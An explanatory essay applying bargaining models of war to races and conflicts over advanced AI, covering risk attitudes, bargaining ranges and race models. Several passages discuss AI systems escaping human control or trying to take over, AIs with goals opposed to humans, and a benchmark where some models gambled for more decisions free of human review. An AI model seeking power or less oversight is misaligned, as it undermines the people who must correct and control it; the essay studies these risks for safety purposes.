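# Bargaining over advanced AI when the alternative is a costly fight

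## Three ways a contest over advanced AI can end

Companies, governments and other groups may want the same advanced AI to serve different ends. A contest over AI is a race, a sabotage campaign or a war whose winner controls the technology and decides what it does. Instead of fighting to the finish, the parties can compromise by agreeing on a division of control, resources or policy that is certain to take effect. They can also draw lots and give the winner everything.

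Disputes over what AI may be used for already reach the courts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, opposed the use of its AI for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), while a ruling against the government in a related case remained in force. A contract that allowed some military uses and excluded others would have been a compromise, but the two sides litigated instead.

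The standard tool for analyzing such choices is the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failed negotiation. In the best-known version, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) describes war as a "costly lottery" in which each side has some probability of winning and both suffer losses whoever wins. Another political scientist, Robert Powell (2006), compares this in *War as a Commitment Problem* with the "equivalent costless lottery", a draw with the same chances of winning and no fighting. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars between families by allocating construction contracts by lot. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a blog post by Delaney that applies Fearon's model to states racing for superintelligence, also mentions drawing lots to decide who gets a prize that nobody can usefully split.

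### Utility, risk and mutual gain

Utility is a number for how much a party wants an outcome. Suppose a hospital needs time on a supercomputer to design a drug. Fifty hours would be enough for most of the design, and another fifty would only refine it, so the hospital might assign a utility of 0 to no hours, 80 to fifty hours and 100 to a hundred hours. The end points are a convention, but it matters where the other outcomes fall between them.

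The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If a coin toss decides whether the hospital gets all hundred hours or none, the hospital's expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

The hospital would therefore rather have fifty hours for certain, worth 80, than take the toss, even though the toss also yields fifty hours on average. Economists call this preference risk aversion. It makes the graph of utility against hours concave, meaning that the curve flattens as the hours increase. A broker who resells every hour at the same price has a straight-line graph, values fifty certain hours and the toss equally, and so is risk-neutral. Fearon thinks it plausible that most state leaders do not seek risk when they could lose a war, since they normally want to keep their territory and power, though he allows that Hitler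 may have been an exception.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. If two such hospitals are about to toss a coin for the hundred hours but agree to take fifty each instead, both go from 50 to 80.

### The ecologists and the animal welfarists

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, applies this kind of reasoning to a race for AI. He imagines a future in which two ideological groups hold all the power. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means losing most wild habitats. Both groups are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities, and the winner can impose its values on the whole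 reachable future.

The two sides have equal resources, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each side.

Tomasik then sketches a deal. The welfarists would eliminate 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't need. They would keep some copies of everything for diversity, and add robot animals and simulations in which nothing suffers. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as complete victory. Each side would then be guaranteed 60 percent of the value of complete victory, instead of a gamble worth 50 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much ecologists would mind such losses.

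The extra ten points come from how compatible the two groups' values are. The ecologists in the story care more about species diversity and majestic animals than about the number of organisms, while the welfarists care about the amount of suffering. A great deal of suffering can therefore disappear with little loss to what the ecologists value most.

Tomasik also represents this as a curve. In one version, if the welfarists receive utility W, the ecologists can receive at most 100 − W²/100. The ecologists lose little from small concessions. Giving the welfarists 20, for example, lowers the ecologists' utility by only 4. If the sides settle where their utilities are equal, each gets about 62. If they race instead, their expected utilities fall on the straight line between total victory for one and total victory for the other, which gives each side 50 at even odds. Bargaining theorists would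 call this 50 for each side the disagreement point, meaning what each gets if talks fail.

The gain disappears if the values do not fit together in this way. Tomasik's test case, in a footnote, is a contest between an agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples, with the paperclip agent twice as powerful. Every resource that goes to one is lost to the other, and both are risk-neutral. A guaranteed share of two-thirds for the paperclip agent and one-third for the staple agent is then worth exactly as much to each as the same chance of getting everything, so neither has a reason to prefer the deal.

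Risk aversion can give parties a reason to make a deal even when their values conflict completely. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants a single immortal copy of herself. She needs only a tiny part of the universe's resources, so a deal that guarantees it may be worth far more to her than a slim chance of owning everything. Risk-seeking agents are also possible, at least in theory. An agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size gets four times as much value from a brain built with all the matter in reach as from one built with half of it, so it would prefer an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but does not rule them out.

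These results don't depend on the race being wasteful. In the ecologist example, the winner enjoys the full 100 however hard the sides competed, because the example assumes that nobody spends resources on winning, neglects safety to save time or damages the ecosystems. It in effect compares a compromise with a fair lottery without waste.

### When the race has a cost

Elsewhere in the same essay, Tomasik describes a contest in which fighting does harm both sides. Two evenly matched bull seals fight for a harem of 100 cows, though they could split the cows evenly and avoid injury. Suppose the injuries are as bad for each seal as losing ten cows. Fighting is then worth 40 cows to each on average, while splitting is worth 50. The injuries alone give both seals a reason to split, even though each cow that one gains is a cow the other loses, and even if neither is risk-averse.

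The same point holds for AI in a simple numerical case. Two sides, A and B, want a prize worth 1, which represents control of advanced AI and everything that comes with it. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, whoever wins. In Powell's version of the model, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

Let p = 0.5 and d = 0.2. The winner takes 0.8 and the loser nothing, so each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the same figures in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), a paper on war between humans and AI systems. Together the two sides expect 0.8, because the fight destroys the other 0.2. The value of d is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate of what a real race would destroy.

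How the three endings compare depends on each side's attitude to risk. The table gives the expected utility of each ending to either side. Utility equals the side's share of the prize if it is risk-neutral, the square root of that share if it is risk-averse, and the square of that share if it is risk-seeking. The numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Ending | What a side gets | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse | Risk-seeking |
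|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise (equal split) | 0.5 for certain | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Costless lottery | 1 or 0, even chances | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fight | 0.8 or 0, even chances | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Two risk-neutral sides with wholly opposed values are indifferent between a compromise and a fair draw, as in the case of paperclips and staples. They prefer either to a fight, because the fight destroys a fifth of the prize. Risk-averse sides have a second reason to prefer the compromise to a fight, because it also removes the uncertainty.

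The risk-seeking column gives less support to compromise. An agent of this type prefers fighting (0.32) to sharing equally (0.25), even though it knows that fighting destroys value. Fearon argues that states can always find a peaceful division they prefer to war, but he assumes that they are not risk-seeking. Powell points out that even risk-seeking agents would do better with the draw. A fight is a draw in which part of the prize is destroyed, so anyone who wants more of the prize prefers a draw without fighting. The remaining problem is getting the loser to accept the result.

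If the race for AGI in Tomasik's example also destroyed a fifth of the value of winning, racing would be worth 40 to each side instead of 50. The deal worth 60 would then gain each side 20, with 10 coming from the partial compatibility of their values and 10 from avoiding the destruction.

The comparison assumes that peace is free. Powell notes that states may have to keep paying for the forces that deter an attack, and that they may prefer war if this burden outweighs the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat. In the running example, if guarding an equal split used up more than 0.2 of the prize, both risk-neutral sides would do better to fight. An AI agreement that required very expensive monitoring would have the same weakness.

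### Who the sides may be

Fearon built the model for states and treated each state as a single decision-maker with consistent aims. States are also the most obvious candidates for A and B in a contest over AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace how the narrative that the United States is already racing China has taken hold in the country. They do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that at most one party could win such a race, and that it might not be the United States. The two governments have agreed to talk, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the White House expected a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November.

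Rendall and his co-authors add a possibility that the two-sided model leaves out, which is that a superintelligence might escape human control and win instead of A or B. The model can include this outcome. If each side has a 40 percent chance of winning the whole prize and there is a 20 percent chance that both lose it to the AI, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, the same as before. A risk-neutral side would be indifferent between losing a fifth of the prize for certain and having a one-in-five chance of losing all of it.

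The sides can be companies or factions as well as states. Two companies can race for the same lead, and a company can clash with a government, as Anthropic did. Powell extends the reasoning to factions inside a country, where the costly options include coups and civil wars. It also applies fairly well to factions inside an AI project who disagree about what the system should do. Agreements between companies in one country are easier to enforce than those between great powers, because companies can usually take a broken contract to court and no court can force a great power to comply.

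AI systems can be parties too. Goldstein considers systems that can reason strategically, have roughly human-level power and have goals that conflict with human goals. The argument applies only to systems with roughly that much power, because much weaker ones would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with people. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, consider conflict between AI systems. They call a conflict costly if every agent involved would have preferred some other available outcome, and they warn that a conflict may be costly to humans without being costly to the AIs. For example, a war that ruined cities might destroy very little that two AI systems wanted, in which case their own d would be close to zero and they would have little reason to settle.

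## How the costs and risks of fighting leave room for a deal

In the running example, the winner of the fight ends up with 0.8 of the prize and the loser with nothing. If the loser had handed over the prize at the start, the winner would have had all of it and the loser would have been no worse off. Fearon calls war inefficient "ex post", meaning in hindsight, because both sides would have done better to reach the same outcome without fighting. Both sides also know beforehand that fighting is costly, so he asks what stops them from agreeing on a deal instead.

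Fearon argues that two sides can both expect to gain from a fight and still both prefer some settlement. Many historians and political scientists had seen no puzzle in why states fight rather than settle, because they thought leaders choose most wars deliberately, expecting to gain more than they lose. Fearon objects similarly to explanations that rest on anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could stop them from fighting. Anarchy explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would do so when they could settle the dispute with smaller losses. The puzzle goes away if a side enjoys fighting for its own sake, or if the leaders who choose war leave others to suffer the losses.

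### The bargaining range

Let x be the share of the prize that goes to A under a compromise, so that B gets 1 − x. Suppose that both sides are risk-neutral and value a share of x at exactly x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and pays a cost c_A whatever the result. Fighting is therefore worth this much to A:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A

B wins with probability 1 − p and bears a cost of c_B, so fighting is worth 1 − p − c_B to B. What fighting is worth to each side is its reservation value, the smallest certain share it would accept instead of fighting.

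A prefers a deal to a fight if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers a deal if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently, if x is less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the total cost the sides avoid by settling.

In one example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so neither should accept less than $30. Any whole-dollar split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

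The costs in these formulas are shares of the prize, so they depend on the stakes as well as the damage. Fearon notes that if two states have little to gain from defeating each other, c_A and c_B are large even when a war would do little harm. The reverse is a worry when the model is applied to AI, because a war that would be far too costly a way to settle a border dispute might cost only a small fraction of what the sides think control of advanced AI is worth. The bargaining range would still exist, but it would be narrow, and the sides could easily fail to find a deal within it.

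### Why the range survives risk aversion

The result also holds for risk-averse sides. Each side's utility is 0 for getting nothing and 1 for getting everything, and the costs of fighting are measured in the same units. A risk-averse side's utility curve is concave, so it never falls below the straight line between those two points, and the utility of a share x is at least x.

Suppose a deal gives A a share equal to p, its chance of winning, and gives B the remaining 1 − p. A's utility from the deal is at least p, which is more than the p − c_A it expects from fighting. B's utility is at least 1 − p, which is more than the 1 − p − c_B it expects from fighting, so both prefer the deal.

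Both sides also prefer a range of deals around p to fighting. Let ε be a positive number smaller than both costs, and suppose A's share is within ε of p and between 0 and 1. A's utility is then at least p − ε, which is more than p − c_A, and the same reasoning works for B. The only assumptions about the two utility curves are that they rise and that neither bends upward.

### When fighting destroys part of the prize

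In Fearon's model, fighting lowers A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, whether they win or lose. In Powell's version, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, which reduces only the winner's payoff. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d), or p − pd, to A, which matches Fearon's formula if c_A = pd. Similarly, c_B = (1 − p)d. The bargaining range therefore runs from p − pd to p + (1 − p)d, and its width is d.

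With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side's cost is 0.1 and the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose B knows A's reservation value and offers exactly 0.4. A gets what it would expect from fighting, while B keeps 0.6 instead of an expected 0.4, so B gains all of the 0.2 that fighting would have destroyed.

Powell concludes from this arithmetic that if both sides know all the relevant facts and fighting is costly, B always prefers to give A what it demands, however much that is, rather than fight. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning, for example, it would hold out for 0.72 of the prize. B would keep 0.28, which is more than the 0.08 it could expect from a fight.

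The fraction destroyed can also depend on who wins. Suppose one company in a race would skip more safety testing than its rival, so that its victory would destroy 30 percent of the prize and the rival's would destroy 10 percent. If each is equally likely to win, the careless company's reservation value is 0.35 and the careful one's is 0.45. That leaves 0.2 of the prize to bargain over, the average of the two losses. For risk-neutral sides, the room for a deal always equals the expected destruction, so its size depends on how much a real contest over AI would destroy.

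### How much room risk aversion adds

The square-root curve, u(x) = √x, can show the effect of risk separately from the effect of cost. In a contest at even odds that destroys nothing, each side expects a utility of 0.5 × √1 = 0.5. A guaranteed quarter of the prize gives the same utility, because √0.25 = 0.5. Each side would therefore accept anything above a quarter, and the deals that both prefer to fighting give one side between 0.25 and 0.75 of the prize. Fearon makes the general point that two risk-averse sides have deals they both prefer to fighting even if fighting has no cost.

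If the fight destroys a fifth of the prize, the expected utility of fighting drops to about 0.447, the same as that of a guaranteed share of 0.2, so the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.8.

Destruction alone opens a range of possible deals 0.2 wide, and risk aversion alone opens one 0.5 wide. Together they open a range of 0.6, less than the sum of the two, because a side that already values the gamble at only a quarter of the prize loses just 0.05 more when a fifth of the winnings is destroyed. In this example, risk aversion widens the range much more than destruction does. Its effect would be smaller if the utility curve were closer to a straight line.

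### Sides that would rather gamble

Tomasik's agent with increasing returns, which values a happy brain by the square of its size, reverses this effect. Suppose two such agents compete for the same matter, and each gets utility u(x) = x² from a share x. If fighting destroys nothing and the odds are even, each expects a utility of 0.5 from the contest. To match that, each would need a guaranteed share of about 0.71 (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Together they would need about 1.41 times the matter available, so no guaranteed split can give both agents as much as they expect from fighting.

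These agents can reach a deal if fighting would destroy enough of what is at stake. If it destroys a fraction d, fighting is worth 0.5 × (1 − d)² to each agent, the same as a certain share of about 0.71 × (1 − d). Each agent will accept no less than that share, so a deal is possible only when the two shares add up to 1 or less, which happens once d reaches about 0.29. At d = 0.2, each agent needs at least 0.57, so no split satisfies both. At d = 0.3, each would accept 0.495, which leaves a narrow range of deals around an equal split.

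| Utility of each side | Range if d = 0 | Range if d = 0.2 | Range if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, u(x) = x | 0.5 only (no gain) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Risk-averse, u(x) = √x | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.175 to 0.825 |
| Risk-seeking, u(x) = x² | None | None | 0.495 to 0.505 |

A deal is hardest for these agents to reach when the odds are even. If one had a 90 percent chance of winning, both would prefer a guaranteed split to fighting once d passed about 0.21.

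Whether a risk-seeker can reach a deal also depends on the opponent, because a deal requires the two sides' reservation values to add up to less than 1. Even if a fight would destroy nothing, a risk-seeker who demands at least 0.71 of the prize can settle with a square-root opponent who would accept 0.25, since the two demands add up to 0.96. A risk-neutral opponent would hold out for 0.5, so a deal is possible only if fighting would destroy at least 17 percent of the prize.

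### What the result takes for granted

The formulas use one value of p for both sides. Fearon requires only that the sides recognize there is one true probability, even if they disagree about what it is. If both are confident of winning, they may not be able to find a deal both would accept. But they cannot both be right, and rational leaders should know that an acceptable deal exists even if they can't tell what its terms are.

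He also assumes that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like, but a deal requires only one available division inside the range. Suppose the parties could split control of an AI project only into thirds. In the running example, two risk-neutral sides would have no acceptable split, because neither one-third nor two-thirds lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Two square-root sides could accept either split, because both lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Prizes that nobody can split at all raise a separate problem.

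The assumption about risk is harder to pin down because, as Fearon acknowledges, risk attitude has meaning only relative to some underlying measure, such as money. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argues that many published statements about risk-averse states are therefore formally meaningless. Risk aversion is usually defined by a concave utility function, and concavity makes sense only on an interval scale, where equal steps represent equal amounts, as they do for dollars or hours of computer time. International decisions usually have no such scale. O'Neill offers two definitions of risk attitude that don't require an interval scale.

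Control of AI looks like a case where his objection applies. Going from 45 to 55 percent of the votes on a company's board can matter far more than going from 70 to 80 percent. The choice of measure can even change whether an agent counts as risk-averse. If an analyst recorded every division by the square root of the share, the square-root agent's curve would become a straight line. The agent would then look risk-neutral, even though it would accept and refuse the same deals as before.

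The objection therefore weakens general claims that states are cautious more than it weakens the case for a bargaining range. Whether a deal exists depends on how each side ranks particular divisions against the fight, and relabeling the divisions doesn't change those rankings. An analyst predicting a deal over AI should ask whether a government would prefer a specified half of the computing power to an even chance of all of it, which is much more useful than asking whether the government is "risk-averse about control."

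### Are states and companies risk-averse about control?

Fearon offers an argument, but no measurements, for his view that few state leaders seek risk. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler, who would keep accepting bets even though the expected result was the loss of the state and the regime. Tomasik gives a more general reason to expect diminishing returns to control: a group can use its first share for what it cares about most, so each further share matters less.

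Both arguments assume that a partial share is worth having. If a government expected whoever held the larger share of advanced AI to take the rest later, it might see a 40 percent share as barely better than nothing. Its utility would then curve upward over that range of shares, and it would act like a risk-seeker even if it disliked gambling. The underlying problem would be that nobody could guarantee that it would keep its share.

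There is less evidence about companies' attitudes to risk. Employees' attitudes are a poor guide, because an employer can pay people to take risks they would avoid with their own money. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems from the research organization Forethought, gives the example of hedge fund traders. Most are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their bosses design salaries and bonuses to make them trade the fund's money in a nearly risk-neutral way. An AI company whose investors spread their money over many firms might likewise gamble more readily than its employees would, since those investors can absorb the loss of one firm.

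### Diminishing returns to resources in AI systems

Forethought argues that developers should try to give AI systems diminishing returns to resources such as money and computing power, so that each additional unit matters less to them the more they have. In its example, an AI that values every unit equally and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would not give up the attempt for less than half the universe. An AI with diminishing returns might accept far less.

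The proposal recommends the utility curve u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because an agent with this curve accepts and refuses the same bets however rich it becomes. Utility rises toward 1 but never passes it, so even an unlimited fortune has limited value. With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of any fortune, however large, is worth no more than about $69 for certain. Whether people could use this to pay AI systems not to rebel is a separate question.

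Forethought also considers an agent with an α 10,000 times smaller. This agent is indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it is almost risk-neutral in ordinary gambles. Yet by the same formula, it would accept only about $693,000 in place of a 50% chance of an unlimited fortune. An agent can therefore look risk-neutral in every affordable test and still be extremely cautious about a contest for everything. An agent can also be cautious over small sums but stop being cautious when the prize is large enough.

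The proposal does not assume that AI systems will have such curves without training, and a risk-neutral paperclip agent like the one described earlier would not have them. Forethought notes that people, by contrast, are typically risk-averse about resources, and suggests this is plausibly a large part of why they rarely try to take over the world.

### What tests of current models have found

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured language models' risk attitudes by asking them to choose between gambles and sure amounts. In one test, a model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a guaranteed number of tokens. The researchers varied the guaranteed number to find the amount at which the model was indifferent. Dividing that amount by 20 gives the model's reservation value in an evenly matched contest that destroys nothing.

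OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was indifferent at 7.57 tokens, or 0.38 of the prize. Two parties with those preferences would have a bargaining range from 0.38 to 0.62 even if fighting destroyed nothing. That is slightly wider than the range for risk-neutral parties when fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. The later GPT-5.6 was indifferent at 9.49 tokens, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Room for a deal between such parties would have to come from the cost of fighting or from compatible values.

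Most of the other recent models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were also close to risk-neutral. But all four frontier models in one test became more cautious as the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, they would accept sure amounts between about 8 and 24 percent below the average. Some models also took less risk when choosing for a person than for themselves. When Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 chose for a person, they gave up about a fifth of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk. An AI that negotiated for people might therefore settle for less than one that negotiated for itself.

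One scenario in the study deals directly with control. The model chooses between two sets of rules for its own work. The first lets it make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review. The second gives it an even chance of being allowed 80 or only 10. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble averaged 45, while Claude Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14.

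That looks like extreme risk aversion, but Opus 5 wrote that it chose this way because it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and because oversight could catch errors it would miss. A party that does not want the prize has little reason to fight for it, whatever the shape of its utility curve. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reveal a model's real reasons, and that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves when it acts on its own. They also did not try to separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values additional amounts of a good.

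Other work suggests that training shapes these attitudes to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. This seems to conflict with the drift toward risk neutrality in newer models. Mikaelson's team tentatively attributes that drift to newer models acting more consistently on the averages they calculate. If so, both findings could be true, because tuning could still make any given model more cautious. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that five of six models kept nearly the same rank for caution across three tasks. If this holds, another party could learn something about a model's reservation value by watching how it behaves in other tasks.

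Developers can also deliberately train for risk aversion. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to act like it. Their target was Forethought's curve with α = 0.01, on which a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38. After training, Google's two Gemma models were almost as cautious without the description as they were with it in the prompt, while Alibaba's two Qwen models improved much less. The Gemma models' caution carried over strongly to gambles over hours of computing time, but more weakly to gambles over lives saved or another person's money. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing favorable bets that an agent on the target curve would take.

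A contest for control of advanced AI would involve far larger stakes than any training exercise. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on low-stakes gambles to see whether its caution would extend to enormous ones. According to Forethought, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. The choices were still hypothetical, and no developer can safely give a system a real opportunity to take over the world to see whether it declines.

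## What racing and fighting over AI would destroy

If two sides are risk-neutral, the range of deals that both prefer to fighting is as large as the total loss they expect from a fight. In a contest over AI, rivals may waste money duplicating research, skip safety work to save time, sabotage each other's projects, or go to war. The winner may also build an AI that escapes human control, which would be a catastrophe for everyone, including the winner.

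Rendall and colleagues treat war, loss of control and being overtaken by a rival as three risks of an AI race. Only war and loss of control reduce the total that the two countries could have shared. A country that is overtaken may lose a great deal, but its rival gains by it, so in the bargaining model that risk belongs in p, the chance of winning.

Nobody has measured all four losses. The formal models of AI races mostly use invented payoffs, and none covers every loss separately.

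### Wasted spending, sabotage and war

If two rivals each spend a tenth of the prize's value on the same discovery, one program is unnecessary and the race wastes a tenth of the prize's value. The waste is smaller if the programs try different methods, because at least one is then more likely to succeed.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would also draw resources away from safer uses of AI, such as medical research. They describe a dilemma for the leading country. If its rivals can steal its research, they can keep up cheaply and its lead disappears. If they can't, they may attack its data centers before it builds superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war wouldn't escalate.

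Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing work, although either might risk it if it saw the other's AI improving explosively. They also describe how a race could lead to war without either country deciding to fight over AI. It would speed up the automation of weapons, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis.

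If a war would destroy half the prize, but only one race in ten leads to war, the risk of war adds 5 percent of the prize to the expected loss. Neither paper estimates these numbers.

### Cutting corners to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, deals with skipped safety work. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The paper solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

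In *Racing to the precipice*, the danger can grow when there are more teams or when they are more hostile to each other, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also grows when the teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a stronger reason to hurry.

In a more recent model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also show that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward going faster (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026).

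People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also depended on early habits, the opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind. Each player bore only their own risk, so the experiment did not test how people act when one player's accident would ruin both.

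### Two countries choosing how fast to go

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, a US research organization, model a race between two countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk, without knowing the other's choice.

Exactly one of the two countries builds AGI. It receives a benefit F, and the other receives a smaller benefit S. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to q, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose k, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

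Abraham and colleagues use only letters, but numbers make the problem easier to see. The table gives one country's expected payoff when F is 0.9, S is 0.1, q is 0.25 and k is 0.1.

| This country's choice | Rival keeps the baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the baseline pace | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Accelerate | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 0.4 each. If both had kept to the baseline pace, they would have got 0.5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the race destroys 0.2 in total, as much as the fight in the running example.

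The dilemma arises whenever (0.5 − q)(F − S) is greater than k. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the loss k, and here it equals 0.2. If k were 0.3, a country that accelerated alone would get 0.4 instead of 0.5, so neither country would want to break a mutual slowdown. Each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because the loss would fall on both anyway.

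A mutual slowdown is better for both countries at either value of k. A higher cost makes the slowdown more valuable and easier to maintain without outside enforcement.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and in the meantime they earn returns from ordinary AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, they can sustain a slow pace by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does. This works only if those returns are higher when both go slowly than when both accelerate. They might be higher partly because the countries waste less spending when both go slowly, so this version comes closest to counting that waste. The cost k combines the other three losses into one number.

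Katzke and Futerman think countries are less locked into racing than a prisoner's dilemma suggests. They point out that the usual argument for racing assumes superintelligence could defeat any army. If so, a country that lost control of its own superintelligence would have no defense against it, and rivals would have reason to attack before the system was finished. Even a controlled system could let a small group take over the winning country, and its citizens might lose their democracy.

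They therefore give mutual restraint a payoff of 10 to each country and mutual racing a payoff of 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two payoffs, which contradicts the text.) Each country would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if a country thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

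That conclusion depends on the payoffs, which are invented. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, holding back would make sense only if a country thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Supporters of racing could accept the logic but dispute how dangerous a race would be.

They might also think that a country's restraint has no effect on its rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, disputes this, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. It says that those who favor racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that they may overestimate the benefits of racing.

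### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger does not make everyone cautious when it falls equally on both sides and the race has already started, although people commonly expect it to.

In Tan's model, two risk-neutral countries each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost, I. If the AI is safe, that country wins a prize, V, and in the simplest version the other gets nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer the same ruin, R. The probability that the AI is safe, s, rises with time spent on safety research, but each additional year adds less. For example, if one year gave a 50 percent chance, two years would give 75 percent and three 87.5 percent.

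Deploying first is therefore worth sV − (1 − s)R − I, and letting the other country deploy is worth −(1 − s)R. The ruin term is the same in both, so it cancels, and a country prefers to go first whenever sV is greater than I, however bad the ruin would be.

Suppose the prize is 30, the investment is 10, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. An unsafe AI would ruin both countries, a loss of 100 each. A country that deploys first can expect 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and one that lets its rival deploy first can expect −20, so each would rather deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so.

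Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which countries deploy despite an expected loss. In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. Below 12.5, going first does not recover the investment, and above 37.5, it is profitable even after accounting for the risk of ruin. If the loss from ruin were 200 instead of 100, the region would extend to 62.5, so a worse catastrophe widens it.

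The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one country waits, its rival will go ahead. If neither deployed, both would get zero, so a binding agreement to wait would save them a combined 26. A country expects the same loss from ruin whether it leads or follows, so ruin doesn't affect that choice, but it does affect the choice between racing and a deal. The suicide region contains some very valuable deals, and Tan's model helps explain why countries might find it hard to stop without one.

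The race becomes harder to stop if each country thinks itself more careful than the other, even though at least one of them must be wrong. If a country gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 percent, it expects to lose 40 instead of 20 by following, so going first looks better by 34 instead of 14. Tan calls the extra 20 the "saviour premium" and says the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified competing partly on such grounds.

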